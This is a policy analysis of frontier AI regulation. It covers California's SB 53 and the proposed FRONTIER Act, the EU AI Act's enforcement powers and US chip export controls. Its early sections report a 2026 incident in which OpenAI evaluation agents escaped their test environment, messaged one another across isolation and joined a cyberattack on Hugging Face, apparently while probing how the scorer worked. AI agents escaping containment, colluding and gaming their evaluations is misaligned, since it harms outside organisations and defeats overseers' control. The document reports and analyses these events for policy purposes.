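| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation; an official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies |

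The victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI's role became public within days. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted their colleague Erin Houchin on an advanced AI system, apparently OpenAI's, that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

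SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under that law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of the accounts mentions either. Harm from a cyberattack counts if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is the clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies. That clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit the deception.

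The table applies each law or bill to the breach, counting from 20 July.

| Law or bill | Would it have required a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, because unrequested autonomous behaviour counts if it raises the risk of critical harm | 23 July |
| SB 53 | Only if the deception clause applied | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No, because it had not taken effect | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably, because loss of control counts without an injury | 23 July |

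The FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident matters more here than its shorter deadline, because the deadline only applies to events that the law counts as incidents. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could argue that it had regained control before the deadline period began.

None of these laws would have stopped the attack, because it ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents. A prompt warning from Anthropic might have led OpenAI to check its own tests before July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, with the first breach in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). But Anthropic could have warned others only after noticing the problem, and SB 53 would not have ensured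 that a warning reached OpenAI. Under the law, California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention other AI companies.

The outside reviewers added facts that an ordinary incident form would probably have missed. METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This matters to anyone designing a similar test because the isolation between agents had failed, as well as the barrier around them. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

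OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and the report appeared 37 days after the company identified its agents. SB 53 doesn't require an outside investigation after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let officials demand one from the largest developers, which would be useful when a company has more to hide.

### Evidence on compliance theatre

The first year of frameworks and reports partly supports Koonin's worry about "compliance theater", or paperwork that changes nothing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53 allowed this change as long as the company explained it.

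SB 53 may encourage vaguer promises, because a company that breaks an ambitious commitment now risks a fine as well as embarrassment, and it can avoid the fine by promising less. The fine is small, so this effect is probably weak, but raising the fine without setting a minimum standard would strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements are a better solution than a larger fine alone.

Companies also still assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The judgement may be right, but Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the assessment and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

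OpenAI, however, provides the best evidence that a company's published framework can affect what it does. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). In September it confirmed the rating and limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. These steps delayed a flagship product, and they followed from categories that OpenAI had published in advance.

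It is harder to credit the law because, according to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The recent Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI strong reasons to be careful, regardless of the law. The evidence shows that frameworks can change what a company does, but not that a legal duty to publish them makes the change more likely.

### Who reads the reports and who can act

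Businesses can use published reports to prepare without government help. However, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so their benefit depends almost entirely on the officials who receive them. Some secrecy is justified, as it is for unpatched software flaws.

In California, incident reports go to an emergency management agency. Its staff may be very good at handling wildfires and earthquakes but struggle to judge whether an agent's behaviour in a test was a harmless fault or an early warning. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes a similar weakness in the federal bill. The bill establishes the new official responsible for AI security in a line of its definitions, and the fees it would collect from developers cover only the cost of registering them. Yet that official would write the rules, license the assessors and review every incident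 report. Without a proper budget, the office would depend on the companies to explain their own reports.

Members of Congress are trying to fill part of this gap. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, and from January they will have the power to subpoena those that refuse. A new cross-party caucus plans to assess incidents quickly with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Both groups could draw attention to a problem faster than a new agency can hire staff, but neither could order a company to stop using a model.

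SB 53 does not let California suspend a model either. If a company truthfully reported that its model was about to cause a disaster, the state could warn people, alert the federal government and question the company publicly. But if the company had followed its own framework, there might be no violation to fine. Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, officials who receive such a report will have to rely on the company's cooperation or on laws written for other purposes.

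Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will not identify the companies involved. If OpenAI's lawyers decided that the deception clause didn't apply and the company filed nothing voluntarily, the first summary could omit the Hugging Face breach and still be accurate.

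## The EU AI Act as comprehensive regulation

If a frontier model proves dangerous, the European Union can order the company to take it off the market and fine it for refusing, which California can't do. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is the most developed attempt to regulate all of AI in one law. It covers both the use of AI and the development of the most capable models, which Koonin would rather treat separately. Nearly all of those models come from American and Chinese companies, so the Act also tests whether a government can control foreign developers through their need for its customers.

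### What the Act covers

The Act has four main sets of rules:

- Prohibitions ban some practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases.
- Rules for high-risk uses cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. The provider must manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after selling it.
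- Labelling rules require chatbots to identify themselves as machines and deepfakes to carry a label.
- Rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer, whatever its customers do with the model.

Banning a use of AI, or requiring people to supervise it, is mostly adaptation. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply earlier, when a model is developed and released. They cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

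The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive arm, can add a smaller model it considers just as risky. The Commission can also move the threshold in either direction as algorithms improve, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its threshold.

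Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from these duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open models can be exempt from some of the documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk.

### What a frontier developer must do

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. Independent experts filled in the detail in a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the law. The table lists the Act's duties and what the Code's safety and security chapter adds.

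| Duty | What the Act requires | What the Code adds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it | A written safety framework, which the AI Office can read in full | Transparency |
| Evaluate | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and a report to the AI Office by the time of release | Transparency |
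| Mitigate | Assess and reduce systemic risks | No further development, release or use unless the developer judges the risk acceptable | Prevention |
| Report incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Transparency |
| Secure | Protect the model and the hardware it sits on | Defences against named kinds of attacker, including insiders | Prevention |

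Bernardi and colleagues wanted governments to be told about large training runs before a model exists, and the AI Act's notification rule comes close to achieving this. A company usually knows how much computing power it has booked, so it should be able to notify the Commission in advance.

The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in SB 53. Under the Code, a company decides beforehand how much risk it will accept and may proceed only if the model stays within that limit. Letting companies set their own limits is also the weakness of SB 53. But California can't fine a company for taking too much risk if the company follows its own plan and meets its duties to publish and report honestly. The AI Act separately requires the company to reduce the risk, so the Commission could argue that a company broke the law even if it fully followed its plan.

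None of this amounts to a licence. The developer sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can then release the model without waiting for a reply. If the Commission is unhappy, it has four steps available, which came into force on 2 August 2026:

1. It can request documents and answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the procedure, under which each request must carry a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete replies.
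2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that this can happen before release.
3. It can tell the developer to obey the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets a developer offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
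4. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which is large enough to matter to its directors, unlike California's $1 million maximum.

A recall works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

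### From questionnaires to a likely investigation

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official who said in March, before the Commission had these powers, that larger developers had hesitated to share information, including the training-data summary that the law already required.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty others on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She told dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The safety questions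 covered how outside experts test the models and how the companies monitor them after release.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations during tests. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines don't help in those cases, because they start only when the company notices the incident.

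Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had used only the first of its four steps.

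That isn't obviously too slow, since officials need evidence before they fine anyone. The greater worry is whether they can judge the evidence. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers nowhere near enough (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. An open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing a company used.

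### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

A court may have to decide whether the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say that the current rules don't apply to this pre-market phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

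The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's text partly supports this view, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risk of their internal research.

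The Commission's reading would be the better rule, since a cyberattack does the same harm whether or not the model responsible was on sale. It is less secure as a reading of the law. It makes the Act apply to a test only after the test has gone wrong, so a company that tests carelessly but avoids an accident has not broken the law. If the courts accept this reading, the rule will punish escapes but do little to make testing safer beforehand, apart from the deterrent effect of the fine.

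If it applied, the Code would also have required a faster report than SB 53. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 25 July, a week before the Commission gained the power to impose fines for missing the deadline.

### How far a large market reaches

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company that can't afford to leave the European market has to follow EU rules there. If making a separate European version costs too much, it follows those rules everywhere.

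The AI Act's influence outside Europe depends on the duty it imposes. A company trains one expensive model for the whole world, so if it tests that model for bioweapons risk or secures its weights to comply with the Act, people in the United States and India benefit too. But the company can easily block European users from a product or switch off one feature for them. The Act therefore has a better chance of changing global practice in evaluation and security than in decisions about what to sell.

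Clear cases of the Act changing what a frontier company does worldwide are hard to find. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, but several had safety frameworks before it existed. The training-data summary is a better test because companies did not want to publish one, and anyone can read it once it is public. The results so far are poor. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had still not published detailed summaries a year after the duty began. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the Act has already forced companies to hand over information, but he won't say what information.

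Two large developers have resisted the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta signed nothing. Meta complained in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it stayed in the European market and remains bound by the law. Refusing the Code was a way to argue about the rules, and it had few consequences for Meta beyond closer attention from the AI Office.

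Companies have kept products from Europeans, but the best-known cases concern laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months later than in Britain and America, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones until 2025 and blamed EU competition rules. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its next models that could handle images, in a dispute mainly over training on Europeans' data. These cases show that a company can carry out a threat to withhold products for months without serious damage to itself, but that most companies come back.

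Europe has less influence when the obstacle is another government. Because of US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again and said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers on American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Washington has encouraged that caution. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under EU competition rules, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

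The Act could also spread if other governments copied it, but few have. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the EU with seven countries. Of these, South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, while Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance and information requests and has no penalties for companies. Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators.

Even perfect compliance in Europe would leave much of the risk in place. The Commission can put pressure on companies that want European customers, but a criminal can attack a Spanish hospital with a model that nobody sells in Spain. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory with no European assets. The Act reduces the danger from the leading commercial developers and gives governments some time before other developers catch up.

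### What compliance costs

Opponents of the Act say it will hold back European AI, and there is little evidence either way. The two best-known estimates from before the law passed both concerned high-risk systems. A study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus a few thousand euros for an outside assessment where one is needed. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, used some of the study's figures to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that this prediction treated far too many systems as high-risk and assumed that companies had no existing quality controls.

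Both estimates came from parties with a stake in the outcome. Both used a draft that barely mentioned general-purpose models, so they don't cover the cost of the stricter tier. Nobody can yet measure the cost of the high-risk rules, because they haven't taken effect.

The closest precedent is the EU's data protection law. Independent economists Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps halved. This is a serious warning about rules that apply to every small developer, as the high-risk rules may. But it is a poor guide to rules for about ten companies that spend billions on training, because the expense of writing reports is trivial for them and delay affects them more.

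Investment figures don't show whether the AI Act is holding Europe back. Prabhakar and colleagues report that private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain has no AI Act, so Europe's gap with America must have other large causes, though the Act could still widen it. Small technology firms, which supposedly suffer most under the Act, aren't united against enforcement. When the Hugging Face breach became public, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents such firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

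### Two readings of the delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, an amending law, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, so careful companies had already spent money preparing for the original date.

Critics of comprehensive regulation can fairly say this proves their point. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules on hiring and credit will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. Legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process. In guidance written before the delay, the Commission called its thinking on AI agents "only preliminary". By July 2026, agents were breaking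 into other companies' computers. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, regard the Omnibus as a sign that geopolitical competition is already weakening the EU's effort to write lasting rules.

The Omnibus can also be read as showing the advantage of a law that can be amended, because it added a ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). By 2 December it was illegal to sell or use AI systems that make such images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Eleven months is quick for 27 countries, but longer than the four to seven months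 that open-weight models have recently needed to catch up in cyberattack capability.

The second reading fits the frontier rules better. They took effect on time, and the Omnibus didn't change their dates. They state broad duties and leave the details to a Code, which experts wrote in under a year and can revise without a new law. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards for many kinds of products, and those standards weren't ready. That reflects poor preparation more than AI changing too fast for the law, since a bank's credit-scoring software hasn't changed radically since 2021.

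The Act's prospects now depend more on enforcement by the AI Office than on the text of the law. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in 2024, who broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more to the law's durability than its scope or technical detail. Almost none of them worked in industry, and their opinions are not evidence of what works. But a fine that regulators are afraid to impose won't change what a company does, even if the law defines systemic risk well.

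## US chip export controls and the pursuit of frontier leadership

The United States has influence over Chinese AI developers because they want its chips, much as the European Union has some influence over foreign developers who want its customers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its best chips, and these export controls are its main tool for frontier leadership. Koonin treats American leadership as an aim in itself but doesn't say how to maintain it. He also lists export controls among the measures that states have evaded by buying through third countries or building up their own industries.

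### What a lead could achieve

Supporters of pursuing frontier leadership argue that the leading country can set norms for others, take precautions before dangerous capabilities spread, equip defenders first, and negotiate from a stronger position.

Koonin argues that Americans who worry about biased or intrusive AI have the most reason to want frontier developers to be American, because lawsuits, campaigns and elections have little effect on a foreign developer. That is a good reason to prefer American companies, but such pressure protects people only from the models those companies make. Someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets whatever safeguards its developer chose, and can remove them. The United States also needs strong norms of its own before it can spread them, and most of its rules for frontier developers are still voluntary or limited to disclosure.

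The claim about defenders has better support. Anthropic could give software companies early access to Mythos Preview because it had the model first. But seven months later, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them, so the head start mostly helped organisations with engineers to spare.

Whether a lead in AI gives the leading country time or bargaining power depends on the size of the lead and what that country is willing to give up. The history of the chip controls is the best evidence on both.

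### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The controls also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision, the controls would achieve little, because TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan.

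Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit US export limits. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections. A year later, BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's performance per unit of area. BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch resale and tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times faster, depending on the data format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The US government banned the H20 as well, then lifted the ban in July 2025.

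John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that officials were comparing the H20 with the best American chips rather than the best chip China could make in quantity. He wanted the performance limit on exported chips to stay just above that level. American firms could then compete with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, without giving Chinese developers much that they couldn't get at home. The idea is sensible, but officials would have to know what Chinese factories can produce, and China has a strong incentive to mislead them.

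China can make more of its own chips if it can buy chipmaking equipment. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* describes a House investigation that found Chinese firms bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The sales were legal. Dutch and Japanese rules allowed some sales that American rules prohibited, so American toolmakers lost business and China still got the equipment.

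### The H200 decisions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The US government would take a 25% fee. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began to judge each application separately. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets three conditions. The sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, and an independent American laboratory must test the product. The laboratory checks the chip's performance and security but can't determine how the buyer will use it.

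Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its software, which makes switching to Huawei harder. Opponents thought the risks outweighed this benefit. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. Moolenaar argued that total computing power drives AI progress, so a large number of slightly older chips could matter more than a few of the newest.

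BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate 29,000 chips per run, that would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips were for firms designated as Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Tencent alone had approval for 150,000.

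But Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. American restrictions were no longer the reason for the delay. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

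China is already discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which weakens the arguments both for and against export controls. Chips that China doesn't buy can't help its army or keep its developers dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still argues that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market to grow in. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls, though China's stance weakens it too.

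The episode also gives little support to the case for negotiating from strength. Trump relaxed a major restriction in return for a share of the revenue, with no announced Chinese commitment on AI safety, and China then hesitated to accept the chips. Chips might still be useful in a negotiation over AI, but only if the United States asks for concessions on AI in return.

### Smuggling, rental and copying

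Chinese companies can obtain restricted computing power without a licence, and enforcement has been slow for years. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. Companies on the list need a licence for American goods and usually don't get one.

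Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The listing also covers a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. Smuggling does occur, regardless of what happened at Megaspeed. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, though he maintains Nvidia never knowingly broke the law.

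Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. McGuire thinks it will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because the department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now deny Megaspeed licences by default. Either way, the company keeps the chips it already has.

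Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in Malaysia, which was easier than smuggling them. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. A source quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said that the Alibaba subsidiary had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia.

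BIS published a rule on 16 November to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are for an American company that meets reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises sellers to keep records of how the data centre checks its clients' ownership, so that they can show they didn't know about a Chinese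 customer.

The threshold seems well chosen for limiting frontier training. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26-operation training run. But the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a company could apparently stay under it by renting chips from many unconnected ones. Chips spread out this way would be very awkward for training a large model, but good enough for running many copies of a finished one.

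The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped or transmitted to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. It nevertheless maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025 BIS had warned only that renting chips to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use. A data centre operator who read that warning could reasonably have concluded that other rentals were allowed.

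One argument for allowing some supervised rental is that a cloud company can watch for suspicious use and cut a customer off the same day, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped to Shenzhen. If the government is going to let Chinese developers use a given number of H200s, it keeps more control if they rent the chips than if they buy them.

Chip controls do even less to prevent copying. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but the method is well known and clearly useful. Training the imitator still takes chips, though fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch.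 Companies can make distillation harder by checking their customers and looking for accounts that send questions in bulk, but they can't prevent it entirely while selling public access to their models.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress wants to put much of this into law. The effort gained momentum in November from the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

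| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Sales of less advanced chips, if Congress doesn't block them |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of the location or stock of advanced chips sent abroad | Who is using a chip that hasn't moved |
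| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking tools, after allies have had time to align their own rules | Servicing of restricted machines, with US permission |

Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. An earlier version, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), had no end date and would have required officials to refuse any chip that scored 21,000 or more, which is above the H200's score but below Blackwell's. The limit fell to 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, to prevent Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under the limit.

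For chips below the limits, Mast's version gave Congress 30 days' notice of each licence and the chance to block it with a joint resolution. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 30-day window is still in the bill. The window may give Congress less power than it appears to, because a president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. With the notice, lawmakers would at least have learned about the H200 approvals while they could still object.

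Tracking chips would be useful whatever one thinks of competing with China, because inspectors checking an agreement to limit training would need the same information. An incomplete register of chips is one of the main gaps in current proposals. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

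A permanent statutory ban on Blackwell sales would also prevent the president from offering them to Beijing in return for inspections or limits on training. Many members of Congress will not regard this as a loss, because the last relaxation of the controls was traded for a share of the sales revenue.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

Figures on national computing power are incomplete and quickly go out of date. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had identified and China had 15%, but its list covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Moolenaar's comparison that July was more lopsided: he expected Huawei's manufacturer to produce 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. His comparison leaves out the chips China imports,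 smuggles or rents, so it reflects chip manufacturing more than the computing power Chinese developers can use.

The gap between models is much narrower. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is close to the open-weight lag, as expected given that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

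A rough calculation shows why the controls can't claim all of those seven months. Suppose the United States has *r* times China's computing power now and would have had *q* times as much without the controls. Developers need computing power to grow by multiples to make steady progress, so it makes sense to compare the ratios on a logarithmic scale:

share of the computing gap due to the controls = 1 − log *q* / log *r*

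Epoch AI's figures give an *r* of 5. If the ratio without the controls, *q*, would have been 3, the controls account for 32% of the computing gap. If it would have been 2, they account for 57%. Even if the whole lag between models came from computing power, the controls would have added about two to four months to it. Both values of *q* are guesses, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market.

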